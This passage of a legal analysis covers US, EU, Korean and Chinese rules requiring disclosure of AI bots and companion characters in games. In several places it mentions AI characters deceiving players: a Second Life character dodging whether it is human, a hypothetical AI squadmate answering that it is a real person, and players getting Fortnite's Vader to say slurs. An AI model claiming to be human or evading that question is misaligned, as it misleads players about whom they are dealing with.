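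The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a duty covering harmless bots served no significant interest and violated freedom of speech. The committee replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, and that a bot could still discuss anything as long as people knew it was a bot. It accepted that free-speech protection is stronger where a program delivers words a person wrote. In a game, a scripted bot with a writer's lines would therefore have more protection than a language model improvising similar ones, although players might mistake either for a human.

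Another group, Oakland Privacy, worried about the anonymity of whistleblowers who might one day use bots to publish what they know. This concern is weaker in games, because an "AI" label doesn't have to name the operator.

Under the amendments, public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. If 12 undisclosed bots each greeted the 8 humans in a 20-place match, and a court counted every greeting as a separate violation, one match could have cost the game's studio $96,000.

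The Assembly passed AB 410 in June 2025. In *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned of unknown and potentially significant costs to the courts. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the bill was held in a Senate committee on August 29, 2025. It has apparently died, since it is not in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session that ended a year later.

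That review does include a narrower law, AB 1609, which requires businesses with over $500 million in yearly revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Because the law concerns customer service, it will require a large publisher to disclose its support chatbots but not the bots hidden among players in its games.

### When a companion must be disclosed

The companion chatbot laws apply whether or not a company is trying to sell something. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can address in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like replies, and that can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law has applied since January 1, 2026 (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*).

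The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or Public Act 26-15, defines a companion similarly to California's law but does not mention social needs. A mercenary character who remembers past battles with a player but offers no comfort is therefore more clearly a companion in Connecticut than in California. Connecticut's rules on companions start on January 1, 2027.

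In both states, a company must tell adults that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. California's SB 243 also requires disclosure to users the company knows are minors, whether or not they are likely to be fooled. In September 2026, California replaced these rules for minors with SB 1119 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

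| | California, SB 243 | California with SB 1119, from July 2027 | Connecticut, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated notice for adults | None | None | Every three hours, unless a written notice stays visible |
| Repeated notice for minors | Every three hours, if the company knows their age | Periodically, in long interactions | Every hour, unless a written notice stays visible |
| Duty to prevent claims to be human | None stated | With children | With everyone |
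| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | Also public prosecutors and harmed children | The attorney general only |

Suppose someone talks to a convincing AI companion from 7 p.m. to 11:30 p.m. without a break. In California, an adult would need to see only one notice. In Connecticut, everyone would see a notice at the start, then an adult would see another by 10 p.m. and a 15-year-old would see four more by 11 p.m. The company can avoid repeating the notice by displaying it in writing throughout the conversation. In a virtual world, a mark beside the chat window would probably be enough, but a badge above the character's head might not be, because players can lose sight of it. Connecticut requires notice to each user, so a spoken notice would also have to reach anyone who joins late.

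Connecticut also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, or from contradicting an earlier notice. This applies even where nobody is likely to be fooled and no notice is due. The rule doesn't quite require disclosure on request, because an evasive reply may contain no claim to be human, as with the character at Castaway Cove in Second Life. AB 410 would have required a truthful answer.

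SB 1119 adds a similar duty in California for companions that children use, and extends it to claims of being sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. Unless a parent changes the settings, a companion must not carry a child's earlier conversations into later ones, and a continuous session can last at most an hour. Under the default settings, an AI innkeeper covered by the law could not use what a 12-year-old visitor said in earlier conversations.

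California may briefly have weaker rules for minors. SB 1119 deletes the old duties without delaying the deletion, and most new California laws take effect on January 1. The replacement duties start on July 1, 2027. If the deletion takes effect in January 2027, then for six months companies would have no specific duty to give children reminders, although the general rule about misleading companions would still apply.

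### The exclusion for video games

Both states exclude some game characters from the definition of a companion. In Connecticut, a character must meet three conditions to be excluded.

To qualify, a character must be a feature of a video game or of a gaming system or application. Irvin and colleagues, lawyers at a firm with a video games practice, fear that regulators might deny this status to a character that runs on another company's language model. This seems the least serious of their worries, because the condition concerns where the character appears, not who built the model. Social virtual worlds have a bigger problem, because if a court decided that Second Life is not a game, none of its conversational characters could qualify.

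The character's replies must also be limited to the game. A squadmate who discusses weapons and routes clearly meets this requirement. A fantasy companion who discusses love and philosophy as a character from that world would is harder to classify, because those subjects are not about the game even though the conversation is part of it.

Finally, the character must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on anything else unrelated to the game. Irvin and colleagues point out that the act uses the word "cannot", which suggests that the studio needs technical barriers as well as a written policy. Language models are hard to confine this way, and hardly any would qualify if "cannot" meant that no player could ever get round the barriers. A court might therefore accept barriers that work in ordinary use.

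A character that fails these conditions may still be excluded, because Connecticut has a separate exclusion for narrow tools that deal with one topic or function, unless their primary function is to discuss mental health. This exclusion might cover a chess tutor that occasionally makes small talk. A character that no exclusion covers is a companion only if it meets the main definition, and the company must give notice only if players would reasonably think the character is human.

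### A silent opponent, a tavern keeper and Darth Vader

A silent opponent in PUBG is not a companion under either state's law because players cannot address it in ordinary language, so the exclusion is irrelevant to it. This is true no matter how convincingly it imitates a person or how many players it fools.

An AI tavern keeper in an online fantasy world might chat about anything, remember regular customers, and listen sympathetically when a player comes in after a bad day at work. This character is almost certainly a companion, and the conversation about work takes it outside the game exclusion. If human players also run taverns there and the AI has an ordinary name, a reasonable person could mistake it for a human player, so the company would have to disclose that it is an AI. If the game labels all its tavern keepers as AI, that label may already be enough notice. The company would still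 need a way to detect expressions of suicidal intent and refer the player to help.

Fortnite's Darth Vader is harder to classify. Epic added the character in May 2025, before either law applied. If it kept no memory of players after a match, Epic could argue that it was not a companion because it could not sustain a relationship. If it did keep that memory, Epic would need the game exclusion. Connecticut's list of topics does not include bad language, so the slurs that players got the character to say would not by themselves have disqualified it from the exclusion. But players who can get a character to say slurs can probably also get it to discuss depression or their homework.

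Even if Vader were a companion, Epic would probably not have to give players notice, since hardly anyone would think a person was controlling him. Epic would still have to prevent him from claiming to be human. In the films, Vader is a man under the armour, so if a player asked whether he was human, the answer in character would be yes. Epic could argue that this was fiction and not a claim about the software, but it would be safer to have Vader break character for that question.

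It is also unclear who would be responsible for the characters that outside developers put into their own Fortnite games with Epic's tool. Connecticut's law excludes anyone who supplies an AI system to another company without solely determining how it is used or how people encounter it. This exclusion clearly helps Google, which supplies the model, and perhaps ElevenLabs. Epic might claim it too, because the developers decide who each character is and where it appears. In that case, a hobbyist who built a small game could have the same legal duties as an AI company.

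### Games about grief, romance and violence

Irvin and colleagues mainly object that the exclusion punishes serious games. They mention *That Dragon, Cancer*, in which parents retell their four-year-old son's illness, and *The Witcher 3*, in which players can pursue romances. Studios could build similar games with AI characters. But in a game about losing a child, an AI character who could talk about the father's despair would lose the exclusion because it would be discussing mental health, even though despair was the subject of the game.

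This objection is strong for grief and trauma but weaker for the other themes. Violence against others is not a topic that Connecticut rules out, so an AI character could describe a battle or an execution if it belonged to the game. Romance is allowed as well, as long as the character cannot discuss sexually explicit conduct. (A romantic character that lost the exclusion for some other reason would face a further problem, because Connecticut requires measures to prevent companions from having romantic interactions with minors.)

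A game that loses the exclusion is also not banned, but its studio has to follow the rules for companions, some of which cost much more to meet than others. A notice is cheap. A system that detects suicidal intent in free conversation, and can tell a player's real distress from a line spoken in character, is much harder to build. Irvin and colleagues expect these costs to fall hardest on independent studios, which make many of the more inventive games. Business groups made similar complaints about SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records one group's warning that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

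Legislators wanted to protect lonely and vulnerable people, especially teenagers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection" and refers to a loneliness epidemic. The conditions on games fit this purpose because a teenager can become attached to a game character as easily as to one in a chat app. If every game character were exempt, a company could also avoid the law by adding a simple game to its companion app.

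That is a good reason to require safeguards in games with open-ended conversation, but it doesn't explain why a character that discusses only the game should be exempt from disclosure too. The exclusion removes every duty. A legislature could instead require disclosure for any game character that people might mistake for a human, and require suicide detection only for characters that can discuss anything. Studios making games about grief would still face the more expensive duty, so this would answer only part of their objection.

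### Different rules in different states

Irvin and colleagues counted 12 states with laws on chatbots or AI companions in July 2026. A bill then awaiting the governor's signature in Hawaii would make it the 13th. The total depends on which laws are included, since states name and define these systems differently.

Idaho, Oregon and Washington have game exclusions similar to Connecticut's, and Washington's law takes effect in January 2027. New York and Nebraska have no such exclusion, so an AI squadmate that talks only about tactics could be exempt in Connecticut but covered in New York. New York's definition is slightly narrower in another way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that it refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or start conversations unprompted, so a game character that does neither may fall outside it.

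A studio that sells one game nationwide will probably find it simplest to label its talking characters in every state. Irvin and colleagues suggest voluntary disclosure even for publishers who think the exclusion covers them, because it may reduce the risk of being accused of deceptive design.

Players have limited power to enforce these laws themselves. Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A player whose only complaint is having spent time befriending a bot without knowing it may find an injury hard to prove. In Connecticut, that player could only complain to the attorney general, who might not act.

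The federal government could also weaken state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 requires a review of state AI laws, but Irvin and colleagues note that child safety protections are one of its few exceptions. Connecticut's hourly notices for minors may therefore be more likely to survive than its three-hourly notices for adults. The order cannot repeal either on its own, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

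### Bots that only play

The companion laws cover few of the AI players that people have complained about. The unlabelled bots in PUBG, Fortnite and Marvel Rivals compete with people but don't hold conversations with them. A studio could avoid the laws by removing chat from its bots, which would also remove one way players recognize them as bots.

This is partly intentional, because a silent bot cannot encourage self-harm or persuade a teenager to keep secrets from their parents, and so poses little of the danger that worried legislators. But it can still mislead people about their own skill or about whether they have any human company. Companion laws protect people's mental health much better than their interest in knowing whom they are playing with.

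An AI teammate that talks can also be exempt from the companion laws in California and Connecticut. Suppose a studio gives the fourth place in a squad to an AI with a human voice and an ordinary username, and limits it to discussing tactics. If the AI stays within that limit, the game exclusion applies in both states. The studio then doesn't have to disclose the AI, and the ban on claiming to be human doesn't apply. If a squadmate asks, "Are you a real person?", the AI could answer yes without breaking those laws. That answer would probably still count as talk about the game, because the question is about who is playing.

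If a studio passed its bots off as human players, SB 1001 would help only if the studio did so to influence a sale or a vote. False-advertising law would help mainly if the studio had advertised human opponents, as Papaya did. Legislators could close much of this gap in disclosure law by reviving AB 410's test, which was whether a reasonable person could believe the bot is human, and applying it to bots that play with people as well as those that talk to them. The European Union has come closer to this, with a general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

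## The European Union's duty to tell people they face an AI

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation, is taking effect in stages. Since August 2, 2026, its Article 50(1) has required companies to let people know when they are interacting with an AI. The rule covers much more than AI companions and sales pitches, and unlike the laws in California and Connecticut, it has no exclusion for games.

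The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official copy of the text, requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, adds that providers outside the EU are also covered if people use the system's output there. KRAFTON in South Korea and NetEase in China can therefore be required to notify players in Europe. Existing systems had no grace period, so bots in a game since 2020 had to comply on the same day as new ones.

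A studio that builds a talking character on Google's model is probably the character's provider, because it offers the finished system under its own name. The games lawyer Lejman says the studio usually fulfils the duty in practice, and advises studios to specify in their licence agreements who is liable for labelling.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably follow them, as Conventus Law (2026) predicted in a commentary on the May draft. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, already repeats them almost point by point in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*.

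### Four conditions

Article 50(1) applies only if the software is an AI system, its provider intends it to interact with others, the interaction is direct, and the other party is human.

Interaction can consist of actions as well as words. The European Commission describes it as a two-way exchange "of information or actions" with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". If a player fires at a silent trained opponent, which dives behind a wall and fires back, each is responding to the other, so the exchange seems to meet this description. No example in the guidelines confirms this, and most of the examples concern chatbots, companions and avatars. A studio could also object that the Commission's question-and-answer page describes direct interaction as the AI itself communicating with the person. But that page is a simplified summary, and the guidelines expressly include systems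 that act in a virtual environment where people can perceive them. The broader reading is therefore more convincing, and it would cover the silent opponents that American companion laws do not.

An interaction is direct when the AI's output reaches the other person without passing through a human. If a player asks a chatbot for tactical advice and passes it on to the squad, the squad has not interacted directly with an AI. Accounts controlled by both a person and an AI are harder to classify. When a person steers an avatar and a language model writes the avatar's lines, the guidelines call for disclosing that the lines come from an AI if the model also sends them, but not if the person properly reviews and sends each one.

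The last condition leaves out virtual environments where the AI has no direct contact with people, such as a training match between two copies of an agent.

The table below applies these conditions, and the exception for obvious cases, to four AI players. No court has ruled on any of them, so "settled" means that the Commission has given nearly the same example.

| AI player | Does anyone owe notice? | How certain? |
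|---|---|---|
| Conversational character with a realistic avatar in a virtual-reality lobby | Yes, its provider | Settled |
| Trained, silent opponent in a multiplayer match | Yes, and a general notice is probably not enough | Inference |
| Scripted bot | Probably nobody | Inference, and the definition is disputed |
| User-run agent | Its developer, but not someone who merely runs it | Fairly clear for commercial agents, inference for hobby projects |

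### Whether a scripted bot is an AI system

To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that uses minimax. Such a program looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. It can beat nearly all human players without having learned anything from data. A shooter bot scripted to fire at any visible enemy is simpler still, so it should also fall outside the definition.

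But the same document includes systems that reason from rules and facts encoded by human experts, and it lists "search and optimisation methods" among their techniques. Minimax is a search method. The Counter-Strike bot κBot was scripted with logic programming, in which software draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, so it could plausibly be either included or excluded.

Lawyers noticed the problem early. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the choice of examples and said the guidelines magnified the Act's contradictions about human-written rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objected to the treatment of logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The Commission excludes it as a technique for improving mathematical optimisation, but the council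 argues that it meets the definition of an AI system when used for other purposes. The Commission itself says that no list can decide the matter automatically and that each system needs its own assessment.

Two opponents can behave identically on screen, yet the studio may have to disclose only one of them. A studio that wants to avoid labelling its bots therefore has a reason to keep writing their rules by hand. PUBG's ordinary bots could fall into either group, depending on how KRAFTON built them, which players can't see. PUBG Ally is easier to classify because it uses a language model, even though its combat is scripted.

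Article 50(1) would probably not have covered Papaya's bots, even if the algorithm that set their scores counted as an AI system, because customers exchanged nothing with them.

### When the AI is obvious

The obviousness exception applies if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise they were dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants providers to identify the people likely to meet the system, including those outside its target audience, and then consider what an average member of that group would recognise. Providers must demonstrate that the exception applies, and should use it only where there is "almost no doubt left". The Commission adds that people who know AI systems exist do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it, which directly answers Papaya's claim that customers "fully expect" bots.

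The guidelines give one gaming example of an obvious AI, an NPC in a single-player game. The example applies only if the nature of the game makes it clear that no other person can take part, and if every user, including vulnerable ones, finds it obvious that the character is an AI.

A multiplayer match fails the first requirement even if it contains one human and 99 bots, because other people could have been in it. Lejman draws the line in the same place, at games where someone might mistake an NPC for another player. The single-player case is only an example, however, so a studio can still rely on the general test to argue that a multiplayer NPC doesn't need a label. That argument would be reasonable for a blacksmith who stands behind the same counter all day selling swords, but very weak for a squadmate with an ordinary username.

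The exception is harder to use when minors are likely to be present, because the Commission then expects less knowledge and caution of an average audience member. The Commission also rules out the exception for systems open to the general public if the AI would be less obvious to vulnerable users. The exception can still cover single-player games open to everyone, so Conventus Law's view that the May draft had already "largely closed" it for general audiences is a little too strong for the final version.

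Fortnite's Darth Vader would be a harder case in Europe than under the American laws. Epic would have to consider a nine-year-old who has just been talking to real people over voice chat and then hears Vader answer a question in a convincing human voice. Some children that age would surely think a real person was speaking. An adult age rating would not automatically solve this problem for another game, because the test depends on the foreseeable audience and children often play games rated for adults.

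Another example concerns virtual reality, where AI systems in immersive environments may have "realistic avatars or voices resembling humans". Children, elderly people or people with disabilities may not easily tell these systems from humans, and AKOS describes notice in this situation as mandatory. A lifelike AI greeter that chats with visitors in a virtual-reality lobby would therefore require notice.

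The duty is less certain to cover an AI-controlled cartoon fox that talks, because AKOS refers only to characters that closely resemble real people. But humans also use such avatars in worlds like VRChat, so if the fox has a natural voice, its provider should assume that it has to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

### What counts as telling the player

People must receive the information "in a clear and distinguishable manner" no later than their first interaction. According to the European Commission, a prominent notice before the first interaction, repeated at the start of each session, is usually enough. Each new person must receive a notice, so a lobby greeter's spoken introduction would not cover a visitor who joins later, but a badge that stays visible would. For voice conversations, the Commission suggests a spoken statement but does not consider a distinctive tone sufficient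 on its own.

The guidelines also list forms of notice that are not enough on their own, including terms and conditions, separate documentation, invisible watermarks, vague words such as "assistant", and general statements like "Services on this website use AI". Information under several layers of menus is also inadequate. Meta's help page about AI characters in Horizon Worlds would therefore not be enough by itself, and neither would Fortnite's support page, which links to two posts from 2019. If PUBG's bots are AI systems, its 2020 announcement would not be enough by itself either.

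Suppose KRAFTON instead displayed "12 of the 20 participants in this match are AI" on the loading screen. This would be a much better general notice because it is prominent, specific to the match and early enough. KRAFTON could argue that everyone would know before first contact that they will be interacting with AI systems, and that the Commission wants notices to be proportionate and not to disrupt the experience needlessly.

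The case against relying on a loading-screen notice is stronger. Under the guidelines, people should learn that "the interacting counterpart" is not human, and general statements that aren't specific enough to the AI's outputs and interactions don't suffice. The stated purpose is to let people adjust their trust, which a player can hardly do without knowing which 12 participants are AI. Each AI player therefore probably needs its own label, though a court could accept the loading-screen notice for a silent opponent that nobody confides in.

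In a shooter, a label above an opponent's head might come too late, because the first interaction may be a shot from someone the player never saw. A list of participants shown before the match, marking each AI player, would inform people in time. AI teammates have to be labelled too, or players could still mistake a bot for a friend, as happened in Marvel Rivals.

Providers must also make sure that the AI discloses its nature when someone asks. This goes further than Connecticut's rule against claiming to be human. The character at Castaway Cove in Second Life, which answered the question by promising to talk later, would fail the European test even though it didn't directly lie. Disclosure is also due when the conversation suggests that someone is confused. If a player writes "great game, are you here every Tuesday?" to an AI squadmate, the squadmate should explain what it is, though the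 player hasn't asked. The guidelines leave open what a bot that cannot read the chat should do, but the game could answer on its behalf.

The EU sets no fixed interval for reminders, such as Connecticut's three hours. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary for children, for AI companions to whom people may become attached, and for immersive settings where users may be in distress. All three cases could apply to a sympathetic AI character in virtual reality, such as a tavern keeper.

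### Agents that act for someone else

The European Commission says an AI agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its developer can't predict whom it will meet, the agent should identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

An agent entering a battle on Pokémon Showdown could comply by opening with, for example, "I am an AI agent playing for [owner's account name]." The guidelines don't specify whether a pseudonym is enough. It would usually be enough for other players, who need someone to hold responsible more than they need a legal name.

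A court may reject this addition, because Article 50(1) requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI but doesn't mention the person behind it. Conventus Law points out that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission considered adding such concepts to the legislation but decided not to. It is unclear whether a studio's own bot counts as an agent, since the Commission's examples are tasks such as making bookings and negotiating contracts. If it does, a studio's bot in a cash tournament would have to disclose that it plays for the studio.

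The duty falls on the agent's developer. Someone who only runs a commercial agent is at most a deployer, the Act's term for a person or body that uses an AI system under their own authority. Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers, so users can apparently tell an agent not to disclose that it is an AI without breaking this rule, although its developer should have designed it to refuse. A website that only hosts the match has no duty under the article either, so a register like the one Smogon is planning for Pokémon Showdown still has a purpose.

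Hobbyists who build their own agents may have to disclose them, because the Act excludes "purely personal, non-professional activity" only from the duties of deployers. Private individuals can also be providers, and the guidelines treat an organisation that builds a system for its own use as one. Read literally, these rules would require a hobbyist in Germany who wrote something like Jaxcalibur and entered it on a public ladder to notify every opponent, but not a friend who downloaded and ran the same program. A court might hesitate to treat a weekend project this way, though probably less if the hobbyist had published the program for others to use, since free and open-source systems have no exemption from Article 50.

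### Research on people who don't know

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the European Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation do not have to tell participants that they are speaking to an AI.

Meta's test of Cicero closely resembles this example, except that the players typed. If Meta repeated the test in Europe today, Article 50(1) would probably not require it to tell players they faced an AI. The exclusion would probably cover DeepMind's StarCraft trial too. Research ethics rules and data protection law would still apply, and they would determine whether the companies had to ask players first, as DeepMind did and Meta did not.

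Because of the word "solely", the duty returns once a company also uses the system for something else. The Act has a separate exclusion for testing before a product's release, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A studio therefore can't use that exclusion to justify secretly putting an unreleased trained bot into ordinary matches.

This would also complicate an experiment comparing labelled and unlabelled bots in PUBG. The bots are already part of a commercial game, so if they are AI systems, players in the unlabelled group would not get the notice they are owed. KRAFTON could run that group outside the EU. University researchers could run it in Europe with their own game and bots, much as Pfau's team did with Korona:Nemesis.

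### Misleading omissions and generated voices

EU consumer law applies alongside the AI Act. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions about the main characteristics of a product, and it requires traders to describe those characteristics before a customer signs up. The European Commission says these duties apply even where the AI is obvious, and suggests that AI functionality may be an essential characteristic of services such as companion apps.

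Consumer law doesn't depend on the definition of an AI system, so it can cover scripted bots. A company that sold entry to cash tournaments and hid that most opponents weren't real people would face serious legal risk. A company that sold a shooter advertising battles between 100 people, but usually supplied only 25, might also be at risk. Both examples are inferences, because the guidelines don't discuss games in this context. The case against a free game that promised nothing about its opponents would be weaker, as it is in the United States.

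Telling players that a character is an AI also doesn't make a prohibited system lawful. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Lejman reports that the Commission gave the example of AI characters designed to push players into spending more.

Article 50(2) also affects characters that speak with generated voices, because it requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images, video and text. According to Conventus Law, the May draft considerably relaxed this requirement for games where players plainly understood that the content was fictional. Under the stricter final guidelines, content that a game generates live and doesn't store may go unmarked only if marking is technically infeasible and players are made aware that it is AI-generated. The developer of a single-player game that owes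 no notice under the obviousness exception may therefore still want to include one for its voices. For systems already on the market in August, the deadline for marking was December 2, 2026.

### Fines and enforcement

A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A publisher with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million, and an independent studio with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000. Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a live game, the order to correct may matter more than the fine, since the studio would have to add labels or remove the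 bots.

Enforcement doesn't depend on a rival's lawsuit. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, without having lost any money.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If Meta offers AI characters built on its own language models to visitors in Europe, the AI Office would supervise them. National authorities would supervise most bots that creators add to their worlds.

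Some of those authorities may not be ready. EU countries had until August 2025 to name them, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. In an August notice, the Commission acknowledged that enforcement depends on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources. By early December, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or an order over an AI player in a game. Four months is a short time for such a case, and the authority handling the first one would probably have to decide whether the bot was an AI system.

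### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category for sensitive fields such as health care and hiring. A conversational teammate would need a notice, but a silent trained opponent probably would not, because it generates no text, sound or images and is not used in a sensitive field. The duty applies to the product, so a statement that the game uses generative AI may be enough without a label on each character. The maximum fine for failing to give notice is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

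China regulates AI-generated content through its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, which require visible or audible labels on generated text, audio, images and video. For virtual scenes, the notice must appear on the opening screen, and the company may add more notices later. These rules would require a label on an AI character's speech, but they don't address whether a silent opponent is a person. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft would require companies to tell users prominently that they are not dealing with a human, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.
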